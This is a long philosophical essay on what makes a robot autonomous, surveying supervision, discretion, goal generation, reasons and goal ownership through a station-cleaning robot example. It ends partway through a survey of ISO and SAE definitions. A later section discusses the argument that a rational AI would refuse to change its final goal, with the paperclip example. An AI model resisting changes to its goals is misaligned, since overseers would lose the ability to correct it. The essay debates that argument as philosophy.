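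How much discretion a robot has doesn't determine how closely people supervise it. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat checking the work as a separate task, which the client can do herself, give to the agent or a third party, or skip. A station manager could therefore give a robot the broad task of keeping the station presentable and still watch its every move. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which is similar to the supervision criterion, and treats agency separately. An agent that does huge numbers of calculations in the background without involving the user can thus have high autonomy.

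Engineers who base autonomy on discretion have therefore given up the supervision criterion, or at least added to it. They also need to require competence, because discretion is only permission to choose how to do a task. The manager can give that permission to any robot by telling it to keep the station presentable, even one that can only follow a painted line.

### Goals that come from motivations

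In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) agree with the philosophers that an autonomous agent has to generate its own goals, but they think even a robot on a production line can do this.

They define three nested classes. An object has attributes and can perform actions, including supporting or containing things. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to someone else. A coffee cup on a table is an object, but it becomes an agent when someone uses it to hold coffee. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may generate the goal of robbing a bank.

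In Luck and d'Inverno's account, a cup gets its goal from the person drinking from it. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so they conclude that some agents must generate their own goals from motivations. They call these agents autonomous.

Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a robot that fits tyres to cars. Its motivations are achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (maintaining power) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally generates goals to attach tyres, but it may instead generate a goal to recharge when its power runs low, or to pause when it is close to overheating. They call the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

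In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (2003), Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe give each motivation a fixed or variable strength. In one simple scheme, the strongest motivation controls the agent. Suppose the concourse robot has a motivation to clean, fixed at 5, and a hunger that rises from 0 on a full battery to 10 on an empty one. At 80% charge, hunger is 2 and the robot cleans. Below 50%, hunger exceeds 5 and the robot generates the goal of recharging, although nobody has told it to.

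But a programmer could get the same behaviour with a single rule: recharge when the battery falls below 50%. Few people would think this rule gave the robot an agenda of its own. The designer also chose both motivations and their strengths, and the tyre robot's "achievement" is the factory's purpose. If the cup's goal comes from the drinker, the tyre robot's motivation seems to come from the designer in the same way.

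Luck and d'Inverno can answer that motivations are "non-derivative", meaning that nothing else inside the agent produces them, and that people do not choose to feel hunger either. This is a fair answer, but it makes autonomy very easy to achieve. Because they treat autonomy as absolute, a scrubber with a hunger variable would be as autonomous as the manager. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain why some built-in motivations belong to the robot and others only to its designer.

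### Acting for reasons

An agent that acts for reasons might be autonomous even if it did not invent its goals. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, take this view and reject freedom from control as the criterion for autonomy. They imagine a child who says two plus two is five and defends the answer as his autonomous choice. They think the child has confused autonomy with doing whatever he likes.

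Hooker and Kim hold that an autonomous action can be explained both by its causes, such as events in a brain or a circuit, and by reasons that we can sensibly attribute to the agent. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both kinds of explanation, but a hiccup itself has only causes. A mosquito's bite also has only causes, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito deliberated.

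On this account, it doesn't matter much who set the task. A person who cleans a hall because her employer asked her to and she thinks the request sensible acts for reasons. To be autonomous, a machine would have to form its own "action plans", rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and test whether the reasons were coherent.

Hooker and Kim derive ethics from this test. Suppose a machine lies simply because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, so lying would no longer achieve its purpose. Hooker and Kim conclude that the reason contradicts itself and so cannot explain the action.

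The test has to apply to the real reason behind a rule. One example is a designer who wants a self-driving ambulance to use its siren on routine trips. The designer could write hundreds of narrow rules, each for one pair of addresses at one time of day. Any one of these rules would do no harm if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, other drivers would ignore the sirens.

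The concourse robot is not autonomous on this account because it has no reasons for cleaning, only causes. Hooker and Kim say the same of a robot's neural network, whose output causes behaviour without being a reason for it. But another robot given the same task by people could be autonomous if it could form and test reasons for carrying it out, so the concourse robot's failure does not depend on who chose its ends.

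The weakest step in Hooker and Kim's argument is from coherent reasons to ethical ones. A swindler's reasons are unethical, but they still explain his swindling to a jury. Hooker and Kim reply that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency, but this makes it hard to blame the swindler for what he chose to do. We can accept their link between autonomy and reasons without requiring the reasons to be ethical. A robot could then be autonomous and still act unethically.

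### Autonomous from whom, and about what?

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, claims that autonomy is a relation, whereas the argument so far has treated it as something a robot either has or lacks. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) develop the idea in *Founding Autonomy*. An agent is autonomous from other agents, or from its environment, with respect to a particular goal and a resource it needs. Otherwise, it depends on them.

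Calling the concourse robot autonomous is therefore incomplete without saying from whom and about what, just as calling the station "north" is incomplete without saying north of what. If the manager tells the robot to "clean the hall by six", it is autonomous from her about the order in which it cleans the bays, but not about the purpose of the work. It is not autonomous from the electricity company about power. If it has to send a picture to a call centre whenever a suitcase blocks its way, it is not autonomous from the call centre about how to deal with suitcases.

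The argument that a robot isn't autonomous because people set its tasks shows only that the robot isn't autonomous from those people in its goals. Engineers can accept this. In Castelfranchi's terms, the robot may still have executive autonomy, which is autonomy over how it carries out a task, even if it lacks motivational autonomy, which is autonomy over its goals.

The relational view also helps with a conflict between two intuitions that Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, found within AI. One is that an agent has less autonomy when its surroundings determine its behaviour, and the other is that an agent following a plan laid down in advance is a mere puppet. A robot that changes direction whenever it bumps into something depends on the obstacles it meets, while one that follows a stored route depends on the technician who drew it. Boden argues that the intuitions can be reconciled.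 If autonomy is relational, each intuition concerns a different thing that the robot might depend on.

But a person can be independent of others and still fail to govern themselves. A compulsive gambler alone with a slot machine may need nobody's permission to play and still be unable to stop. Either the relational view must account for this inner failure, or "autonomous from" does not capture everything philosophers mean by autonomy.

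Ferreira's theory has a similar difficulty. For Ferreira, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals come from. A mandate authorises the agent to act on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. A game-playing agent that trains against itself counts as autonomous, while a coding agent that works for a developer is "delegated". The concourse robot, if it qualifies as an agent, is also delegated, because the manager can withdraw its mandate.

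A more sophisticated cleaning robot might carry on cleaning an empty hall after the railway company collapses, its mandate over the robot lapses, and nobody takes that mandate over. By Ferreira's rule, the robot would have become autonomous, although nothing inside it had changed and the manager had chosen the goal of a clean floor. The rule makes sense for deciding who must answer for the robot, since Ferreira holds that responsibility then rests with its current owner, but it is less convincing as an account of self-government.

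### The employee and the soldier

Being given a task by a person does not by itself rule out autonomy, since people also receive tasks from others. If the robot breaks down and the manager hires a cleaner to clean the hall by six, she has not chosen the job's purpose any more than the robot did, yet nobody concludes that she is not an autonomous person.

The cleaner differs from the robot in her relation to the task. She accepted the job, can refuse an order, and can leave. She also has ends of her own, such as paying the rent, and cleaning the hall is a means to them.

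Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish adopting another's goal from merely serving it. In their theory, an autonomous agent adopts another's goal voluntarily, when doing so serves its own motivations, and it may choose to put itself under someone's authority. If Michael asks Steve to help write a paper, Steve can refuse, whereas a cup cannot refuse to hold tea. Luck et al. also describe a man whom a colleague knocks unconscious and uses as a hat stand, so that he serves the goal of holding hats without having adopted it.

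The concourse robot is closer to the hat stand than to Steve. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that giving a machine a task is more like activating it than delegating to it, because delegation normally involves some acceptance by the recipient. Falcone and Castelfranchi use "delegation" more broadly, to include cases where one agent merely relies on what another will do anyway. In either sense of the word, there is no agreement between the manager and her robot.

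A soldier is a harder case because she may be unable to resign, and the army may punish her for refusing an order. If she is a conscript, she never agreed to join. But she can still judge an order to be unlawful and refuse it, or obey while thinking it stupid. She has values to judge the order by, even when she has little freedom to act on them.

That lack of freedom still leaves the soldier with less autonomy than the cleaner. According to Formosa, human autonomy requires values that are one's own, a sufficient range of meaningful options, and freedom from excessive oversight. The cleaner would also lose some autonomy if the manager stood over her and corrected every stroke of the mop. Supervision therefore affects autonomy in the philosophers' sense too, although being unsupervised is not enough to make someone autonomous.

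Engineers could easily program the robot to refuse some orders. They could have it refuse to clean a flooded hall, but it would then be following another of their instructions. They could also have it refuse one order in ten at random, but then it would have no reason for refusing. Neither robot would have anything like the cleaner's aims and values, which give her reasons to accept or reject an order.

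Endorsement of one's own desires is just as easy to imitate. Formosa describes Harry Frankfurt's theory that people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. Suppose engineers build a robot with a preference for cleaning and a second preference for having the first. If these preferences count as desires, the robot meets Frankfurt's condition, even though its designers gave it both.

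Philosophers have the same difficulty with people. Formosa discusses a 1950s housewife who was brought up to believe that a wife should be under her husband's control, and who endorses this belief when she reflects on it. Theories based only on how people arrive at their desires cannot easily explain why she lacks autonomy. Other theories also require a person to have the right values, but their defenders must then justify which values are right. A robot built to endorse its orders is an extreme version of this case, because its designers can control everything that shapes its values.

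The philosophers can make a better argument that fits the comparison with employees. The concourse robot is not autonomous in their sense because it has no ends or values by which it could accept or reject the manager's order. This argument does not rule out autonomy for a robot that has such ends and values, even if it takes all its work from people, as the cleaner does.

### Unsupervised without goals, supervised with them

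A robot can be free of supervision without having any goals, as when it wanders about a building at random with no operator nearby. Luck and d'Inverno say that a powered robot without a goal can use its motors only in a random way like this, and they class it as a mere object. Its neglect time also means little, because without a task there is no outcome standard for its performance to fall below.

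A closely watched child is in the opposite position. Suppose a father constantly watches his four-year-old daughter in a sandpit, taking stones out of her mouth and stopping her from climbing the fence. Her attention demand, measured as it would be for a robot, is 100%. But she decides to build a castle, then gives that up halfway through to dig for worms, and nobody set her either goal. She may not govern herself as fully as an adult, since she is less able to examine her reasons, but she has goals of her own that her father can help or frustrate.

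The amount of supervision a robot gets is no evidence of whether it chooses its own goals. A robot that did choose them might well get more supervision. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that a more intelligent and autonomous agent is less passively obedient and more likely to produce something other than what the client expected. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe warn that an agent with its own goals could be very dangerous in control of a tank or a missile. An owner might reasonably leave a robot alone all night because it has no goals of its own, and start supervising it as soon as it acquired some.

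### Should machines be called independent instead?

A second word might prevent confusion between the two kinds of independence. University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) proposes calling machines "independent" rather than "autonomous". It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that robots lack all three because programming and external inputs determine their actions. It warns that calling robots autonomous may encourage people to avoid responsibility for what the machines do.

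The warning is reasonable, but the argument depends heavily on the idea that outside causes determine a robot's actions, which would count against people's autonomy too. Hooker and Kim's two kinds of explanation are meant to show how an action can have causes and still be autonomous. A better case for the proposal is that today's robots do not act for reasons of their own, whether or not anything determines their actions.

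"Independent" is no clearer, because a writer still has to specify what the robot is independent of and in what respect. The concourse robot, for example, is independent of guards but not of electricity. The word also has political associations, since colonies become independent. "Unsupervised" would be more precise for a robot that works without anyone monitoring it.

*Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* objects to loose usage for a different reason. It argues that autonomy means making one's own laws in biology, law and philosophy. It says that roboticists, by applying the word to so many machines, including floor scrubbers, have lost a concept they need for robots that govern themselves, which nobody has yet built.

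Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, would keep the word "autonomy" for robots but qualify it. They distinguish descriptive uses of the word, about what a machine does, from its normative use in human life. They use "embedded technical autonomy" for robots that solve problems in pursuit of aims that people set. They call it "technical semi-autonomy" when a robot also sets some aims of its own while people monitor it, such as a robot that notices its user keeps forgetting the house key and starts memory games to help. They reserve plain "autonomy" for a hypothetical machine with the full range of human senses and thought.

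A buyer would learn more from these labels than from the word "autonomous", but engineers have used that word for decades, and people tend to drop qualifiers in conversation. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe think it matters little what we call autonomy, as long as it gives agents the robustness and flexibility we want. That may be good enough for someone designing a robot, but it is less satisfactory for someone deciding whom to blame when the robot floods the concourse, because calling the robot autonomous can make it sound as if the decision was its own.

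Some writers on social robots object to equating autonomy with independence and argue that autonomy requires interdependence. Designers cannot list every social rule in advance, so a robot in a hospital or a home has to learn how to behave from the people around it. Human autonomy also develops among other people. Castelfranchi and Falcone give this view some support. They hold that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also provide powers and resources that increase it.

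Suppose a new robot with the order "keep the station presentable" asks the porters forty questions in its first week and two a week by the end of the year. The porters' answers have enabled it to manage mostly without them. This is good evidence that a robot may need people to become autonomous. It is weaker evidence that continuing to need them is part of being autonomous, because still asking forty questions a week after ten years would not make a robot more autonomous.

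Defenders of interdependence can reply that the learning never ends, because standards of behaviour change, and that an adult who listens to nobody is a poor model of self-government. But an adult can weigh advice and reject it, and mutual dependence alone does not give a robot that ability. The station needs the robot for clean floors and the robot needs the station for electricity, but the station and its escalators also depend on each other, and that does not make the escalators autonomous.

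## What would make a goal the robot's own?

A robot with ends of its own could accept or reject the station manager's orders, as a human cleaner can. But every goal a robot has seems to trace back to someone who programmed it, trained it or told it what to do. Philosophers and roboticists have proposed several ways a goal might still be the robot's own. The least demanding proposal requires only that the robot choose among goals its designers gave it. Others require it to generate goals, to have a body that depends on them, or to be able to give up even its final goal.

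### Choosing among goals that people supplied

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, start by noting that most people would say a dog has a mind of its own and a chess computer does not, even though the computer outplays almost everyone. A program fixes what the computer does, but they argue that this does not explain the difference, because on the standard scientific view dogs obey the laws of physics as strictly as computers do. Quantum events are random, but scientists generally assume that this makes no difference to animals or computers. Chaotic systems are unpredictable, but they can still be deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next.

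Covrigaru and Lindsay say that even if dogs and chess computers are equally deterministic, they differ in their goals. A chess computer has the goal of winning, but it cannot decide to do anything except play chess. In their view, an autonomous system must be able to select among several top-level goals, as opposed to subgoals. A deterministic machine can do this. For example, a program that compares the battery level with the dirt on the floor and deals with the more urgent one is selecting a goal, even if the same readings would always lead to the same choice.

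They sort goals in five ways and say which kinds an autonomous system needs:

| Kinds of goal | What autonomy requires |
|---|---|
| Built in at the start, or acquired later | Either |
| Created inside the system, or outside it | Either |
| One, or several | Several |
| Subgoals, or top-level goals | Top-level goals |
| Achievable, or homeostatic | Some homeostatic goals |

The top two rows conflict with the common view that autonomous agents create their own goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay point out that the UNIX operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a program, and that a program could generate goals at random. They would call neither autonomous. But someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if both options already existed.

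A homeostatic goal is to keep something within limits. Covrigaru and Lindsay compare a mother who asks her son to wash the dishes with a butler who tells a new maid to always keep clean dishes in the cabinets. The son's goal ends when the sink is empty, but the maid has to act again whenever the clean dishes run out. The thermostat that earlier scored perfectly on fulfilment also has a homeostatic goal, but it has only one, so it has no goals to choose between.

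The concourse robot's nightly cleaning is like the son's task. The robot also recharges, but perhaps only so that it can clean. The manager could test this by permanently cancelling the cleaning and seeing whether the robot still kept its battery charged. If it did, staying charged would be a second top-level goal, and a homeostatic one. The designers could add a third, such as keeping out of passengers' way, and let the robot switch between the goals as conditions changed. It would then meet the central requirement, even though people had supplied all three goals.

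Covrigaru and Lindsay list ten features that make people more inclined to call a goal-directed system autonomous. Besides selecting its tasks and having homeostatic goals, the system should always have an active goal, last much longer than any one of its tasks, and stay in working order as its surroundings change. It should treat what happens around it as information, attend to only some of it, and respond in varied and complex ways. No outside agent should need to control any of its functions fully, and it should need no further programming once it is running. These last two features are close to the supervision criterion, so a month without a guard provides some of the evidence for autonomy, but not most of it.

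Covrigaru and Lindsay accept the account's awkward consequence that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder", a property of how someone describes a system. This view may explain why people would call the improved robot autonomous, but a sceptical manager could not use it to judge whether the goals are really the robot's. A designer could get a robot labelled autonomous by adding two goals and a rule for switching between them.

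### Robots that set themselves goals

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of autonomous operation in artificial systems. At the lowest, a robot works out how to accomplish an assigned task. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer or user defines a reward signal, and the robot finds by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At a higher level, the robot also divides the task into subgoals, practises them separately, then combines the skills. At the highest level, which roboticists call open-ended learning, the robot has no specific task and keeps acquiring knowledge and skills throughout its life.

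An open-ended learner has to decide what to practise. van Lier and colleagues describe robots that use signals based on novelty, surprise or improving competence. Suppose the concourse robot has an arm, free time after its rounds, and a signal of this kind. A novelty signal would reward it for reaching situations it has rarely met, which might send it to a disused platform. A surprise signal would reward it when its predictions fail, as when a door it expected to swing open slides sideways. A competence signal would reward it for getting better at something:

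| Skill | Success last week | Success this week | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing open floor | 98% | 98% | None |
| Opening the sliding doors | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Folding umbrellas | 0% | 0% | None |

With these results, the robot would keep practising with the doors, because it has already mastered scrubbing and is making no progress with umbrellas. It would do this without anyone having told it to open doors, and once its success with them levelled off, the reward would disappear and it would move on.

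The designers still influence these goals through their choice of reward signal. A broken advertising screen showing random static would keep surprising a robot, so a robot rewarded for surprise might spend every night in front of it. A robot rewarded for improving its predictions would soon leave, because it could not learn to predict the static.

Van Lier and colleagues say that the robot "is assigned the meta-task" of learning as much as possible. A task that somebody assigns is human-set by any ordinary standard, but this one leaves far more open than an order to clean the hall. They distinguish between constraints that determine the content of a robot's behaviour and constraints that determine only its form. "Turn left at the kiosk" determines content, while "practise whatever you are improving at" determines only form, so two identical robots in different stations would follow it to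 different goals, which the designers did not choose.

The robot's goals are nevertheless all means to learning, and it drops each goal when it stops learning from it. By Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard, an open-ended learner with a single meta-task has only one top-level goal, so it might be less autonomous than a plain scrubber that switches between cleaning, charging and making way for passengers. Van Lier and colleagues regard setting one's own final goals as a mark of "human or full autonomy", and they do not claim that their robots do this.

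A station manager may not want even this much independence, since a robot that spends its nights opening doors is not cleaning. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) proposes a way to direct such learning. It calls what designers or users want from the robot a "purpose", and the robot's internal representation of that purpose a "desire". The desire focuses the robot's exploration, so a robot with a desire for clean floors would practise moving benches before folding umbrellas. One difficulty is making the desire match the purpose. As the match improves, the robot's self-generated goals will become more useful to the manager, but they will also look more like her own goals worked out in detail.

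It is also hard to test whether a system generates its own goals. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes to evaluate whether AI agents can generate goals and tasks without explicit instruction. At one stage, however, it assesses this by looking at the agents' self-awareness and explanations, and at whether they act safely and within limits of trust. An agent could do well on all of these while pursuing only goals its users had typed in.

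### A body that has to keep itself stable

On Haselager's account, a robot can own a goal it did not choose, as long as the goal matters to the robot's own success or failure. He looks for such goals in the body. A living body maintains homeostasis, keeping conditions such as its temperature and energy within limits. In his view, a robot's goals are its own when they arise from a constant effort to stay stable in this way, in which its body and its controller both take part. This is narrower than Covrigaru and Lindsay's idea of a homeostatic goal, which could concern something outside the body, such as a cupboard full of plates.

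A robot that regulates its energy is therefore, in some way, pursuing its own goal, even though it is not free to ignore that goal. Cleaning is different, because a dirty floor does the concourse robot no harm. On this account, the robot owns the goal of recharging, which the manager cares about only as a means to clean floors, but not the goal of cleaning, which she bought it for.

However, a robot that seeks its charger depends on energy much less deeply than an animal that has to eat.

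| | Robot that seeks its charger | Mouse that looks for food |
|---|---|---|
| What the supply does | Runs the motors and computer | Fuels the body and provides material to rebuild it |
| What happens if the supply stops | The robot stops, with its parts intact | The body breaks down and the mouse dies |
| What happens if the supply returns a year later | The robot can probably start again | There is no mouse left to feed |
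| What replaces worn parts | Technicians | The mouse's own cells |

Eating maintains the body that the mouse uses to find food. Charging only keeps the robot running, and its body would survive without electricity. If the battery goes flat, the manager is left with a dirty floor, but it is hard to say how the robot is worse off. Some roboticists have worked on machines that get their energy from microbes digesting food. A concourse robot of this kind could run on spilled milkshakes and would have to find them, but it could not use them to repair its brushes.

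Haselager's approach offers ways to narrow the gap. Engineers could let a robot's behaviour evolve over many simulated generations instead of designing it, and evolve its body along with its control system. They could also try to give the robot autopoiesis, the continual production of its own parts, as well as homeostasis. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (Meincke, 2018) examines the view that agency arises from the biological autonomy of organisms. Defenders of this view have criticised the idea that giving robots bodies is enough for agency. A robot that made and replaced all its own parts would at least remove the differences in the table.

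Cleaning might also become the robot's own goal indirectly. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe an organism's goals as part of a network of means and ends that connects its simplest movements to how it maintains itself. If the charger worked only after the robot had cleaned the floor, cleaning would serve the robot's upkeep, much as it pays a human cleaner's rent. The manager would have arranged this dependence, but the human cleaner's need for rent money was also arranged by someone else.

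Looking after one's own body is a poor measure of self-government. A bacterium has goals of its own by this standard, because it keeps itself alive, but it cannot consider whether those goals are worth pursuing. A hunger striker can, and she acts against her body's needs for the sake of a cause. The bodily account may explain how anything can matter to a system, but it does not explain how a system could come to care more about a cause, or a clean floor, than about its own survival.

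### Could a robot give up its final goal?

Several writers on advanced AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that a rational machine would never change its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this "the finality argument" and tries to refute it.

The finality argument assumes that a rational agent judges every action by how well it serves the agent's current final goal. Changing that goal is also an action, and it would normally make the current goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent will reject it. Suppose a far more intelligent concourse robot, whose final goal is clean floors, considers reprogramming itself to care about flower beds instead. It expects 350 clean mornings next year if it stays as it is, but only 20 if it changes. Because it does not yet care about flowers, it compares only the clean mornings and keeps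 its current goal. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI whose final goal is making paper clips becomes vastly more intelligent than people and turns the whole universe into paper clips.

One objection to the finality argument is that people change their ultimate aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders reply that people never had a single final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences. Another objection is that an intelligent agent would see that making endless paper clips is absurd. Defenders reply that this projects human attitudes onto a machine. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force, but he disputes a deeper assumption, that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

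He argues that an agent's understanding of a goal changes as it learns. If all the paper and people were gone, for example, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire would still be a paper clip. Defining the goal in technical terms does not fix its meaning permanently, because those terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Today we would hardly know how to carry out an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. A concourse robot that learned about bacteria would have to decide whether a floor that looked spotless but was covered in them was clean.

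This kind of change does not amount to choosing a goal. A woman who has vowed never to eat fish and then learns that whales are mammals may change her diet, but her aim is the same. Defenders of the finality argument can say the same of the robot, whose goal is still a clean floor. Totschnig replies that nobody could predict how such an agent would interpret its goal, and that for all practical purposes it would determine the goal itself. But unpredictability does not make a robot autonomous if it does not make a dog autonomous.

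Totschnig's second argument is about whether the agent will regard its goal as valid. A machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal draws its authority from some value it serves and is pointless without one. Totschnig concludes that the machine would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. An intelligent concourse robot would learn that the floor was supposed to be clean for the passengers. If the railway closed for good and passengers stopped coming, it would see no reason to go on cleaning.

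The best answer to Totschnig is that an agent can understand that a goal is unjustified without being moved to drop it. An atheist can know which foods a religion forbids and eat them anyway. Similarly, the robot could know that everyone thinks it pointless to clean an abandoned station and keep cleaning. To stop because the goal is unjustified, it would have to care whether its goals were justified. If it cared about this from the start, clean floors were never its final goal, and its deeper concern has not changed. If it did not, Totschnig has to explain why learning more about the world would make it start to care.

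Totschnig would say that a general intelligence cannot treat its goal as a brute fact. That is plausible for a machine that asks why it should pursue its goals, but he does not show that every intelligent machine would ask. His more modest claim, that full autonomy is possible, still stands because nothing in this objection rules out a machine that is disposed to ask. He did not set out to show that anyone can build a fully autonomous machine today.

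*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, objects to the finality argument on different grounds. The argument assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, which no agent can. An agent might therefore change its goal by accident. It might also decide by a quicker method, such as taking the first action that looks good enough, which would not always rule out a change of goal. But an accident would not make the new goal any more the agent's own. If the robot began tending flower beds because it had spilled water into its electronics, it would not have given itself that goal.

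Dennis also questions whether an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An agent whose fixed aim was the good of humanity might start making paper clips, decide that there were enough, and move on to something more useful. Many people would call that agent autonomous. Similarly, a person may want to live well all her life but repeatedly change her mind about what that involves. A fixed goal as narrow as "clean the concourse" would limit an agent far more.

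### Human goals come from outside too

If a robot's goals cannot be its own because they came from outside, the same seems true of human goals. Evolution gave people hunger and curiosity, and their upbringing gave them many of their values. A person may have chosen some of her values, but she chose them in light of earlier ones. If we trace these back far enough, we reach something she did not choose.

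This regress is not a problem for Covrigaru and Lindsay, who hold that the source of a goal is irrelevant to autonomy, or for Haselager, whose account lets an agent own goals it did not choose. It even helps the case for open-ended learning. If evolved curiosity does not stop a child's sandcastle from being her own project, then curiosity that engineers installed does not by itself stop a robot's projects from being its own. The cases still differ in that engineers, unlike evolution, act with a purpose when they choose the robot's reward signal, and they may be able to change it later.

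Totschnig's account is more open to objection, because a machine that revises its final goal does so in light of values, and these must come from somewhere. He considers four possible sources: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will. He argues that a general AI would change its original goal whichever of these is the true source. But an agent creates neither the objective world nor its own evolution, so if either is the source of its values, full autonomy cannot require it to invent them from nothing.

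The usual reply to the regress is that a goal is an agent's own if the agent can examine and revise it, wherever it came from. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä quote the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and either identify with them or change them in the light of higher-order values. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, including his father's values, and becomes a peace activist.

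Formosa describes a related theory by John Christman, which holds that people act autonomously if they would not revise their values after learning what had influenced them. Suppose the concourse robot's designers made it scrub twice as often as necessary because a brush manufacturer paid them to. A robot that could examine its goals might, on learning this, check whether the extra scrubbing served any of its other goals, and cut back if it did not. The actual concourse robot cannot use this information, so it would scrub as often as before.

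This reply does not completely remove the regress, because the standards people use to examine their values also come from outside, and a bad upbringing can distort those too. But a person can use some of her values to examine others, as the mercenary presumably used some remaining sympathy for his victims to judge what his father had taught him. An agent with a single goal and nothing to compare it with could not do this, which is a better reason for wanting several top-level goals than the one Covrigaru and Lindsay give.

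Hakli and Mäkelä think that even a robot that could examine its values would not be autonomous, because of how it acquired them. They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that she values many other things more than work. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that programming a robot's values is more like brainwashing than like growing up. Letting the robot learn would not help, because it needs some built-in objective to learn at all and seems unable to get rid of that objective.

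But a robot that needs an objective to start with may later be able to give it up, just as a small child who needs her parents' approval may later learn to do without it. Hakli and Mäkelä, following Mele, also say that an attitude can be compelled even if no agent imposed it. In that case, any evolved drive that people cannot shed is also compelled, and the regress returns. Their objection is therefore strong against a robot that can never give up the goals its engineers gave it, but much weaker against one that can. The robot's revisions would also have to last. If the manager restored the factory settings whenever the robot changed its mind about cleaning, she would be doing to it what the dean did to Beth.

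### Which accounts allow degrees of autonomy?

Most of these accounts make autonomy a matter of degree, but they measure different things. For Covrigaru and Lindsay, a robot is more autonomous the more of their ten features it has, and the more strongly it has them. For van Lier and colleagues, autonomy increases as people leave more of the robot's goals and skills open, and for Haselager, as the programmer withdraws from designing the robot's behaviour. Biological accounts can also allow for degrees within self-maintenance. In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argues that self-production is not enough to explain how organisms make sense of their world. He adds adaptivity, a "many-layered property" that lets them regulate themselves according to what they need to survive.

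The capacity to examine and revise goals also comes in degrees, since an agent may be able to question some of its goals but not others. Totschnig, however, holds that an agent is not fully autonomous if it can never change its final goal.

Michael Wheeler, in the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, describes a proposal by Boden that combines several of these measures. It rates an agent on how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of through outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler treats the three ratings as coordinates in an "autonomy space". A scrubber with a fixed program would score near the bottom on all three. An open-ended learner would score well for experience, perhaps fairly well for self-generated mechanisms, and poorly for reflection.

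Because there are three coordinates, it is not always possible to say which of two robots is more autonomous. One might have learned a great deal but be unable to question any of it, while another has learned little but can revise all of it. Wheeler also thinks that a high score on all three would not be enough for full autonomy, which requires an agent to arrive at its own plan for its life and adapt it with experience. He admits that explaining what makes such a plan the agent's own is a formidable problem. The problem does not yet arise for the concourse robot, which has a cleaning schedule but no such plan.

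## What kinds of independence do laws and standards require?

Lawmakers and standards bodies have had to define autonomy before philosophers have agreed on what makes a goal a robot's own. Five influential official definitions all allow people to decide what an autonomous machine is for. They differ on whether a person may watch it or step in, and only one requires the machine to do its work well.

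### The international vocabulary for robots

*Robotics* (2021), the current edition of the robot vocabulary ISO 8373 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention, based on the robot's current state and what it senses. Presumably, the people who use or program the robot decide what is intended. The mention of sensing adds a requirement to the supervision criterion. A lawn sprinkler on a timer can run all summer without help, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because it doesn't respond to anything.

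The definition rules out intervention but not monitoring. ISO defines an operator as the person designated to "start, monitor and stop" the robot's operation. It does not define intervention, so it is unclear whether pressing the stop button counts. The concourse robot has still done its job by itself if a guard stops it because its shift is over, but not if he stops it because it is about to hit a bench.

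A robot's degree of autonomy depends on the quality of its decisions and its independence from people, but there is no minimum for either. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps the definition. It also describes an "autonomous mode", in which a robot accomplishes its "assigned mission" without direct human intervention. The draft's example is a service robot waiting for a command, so a robot can apparently be in this mode while idle and dependent on a person for its next task.

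### Six levels of driving automation

For cars, engineers commonly use the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from the engineering association SAE International. These levels describe how a system and a person divide the driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
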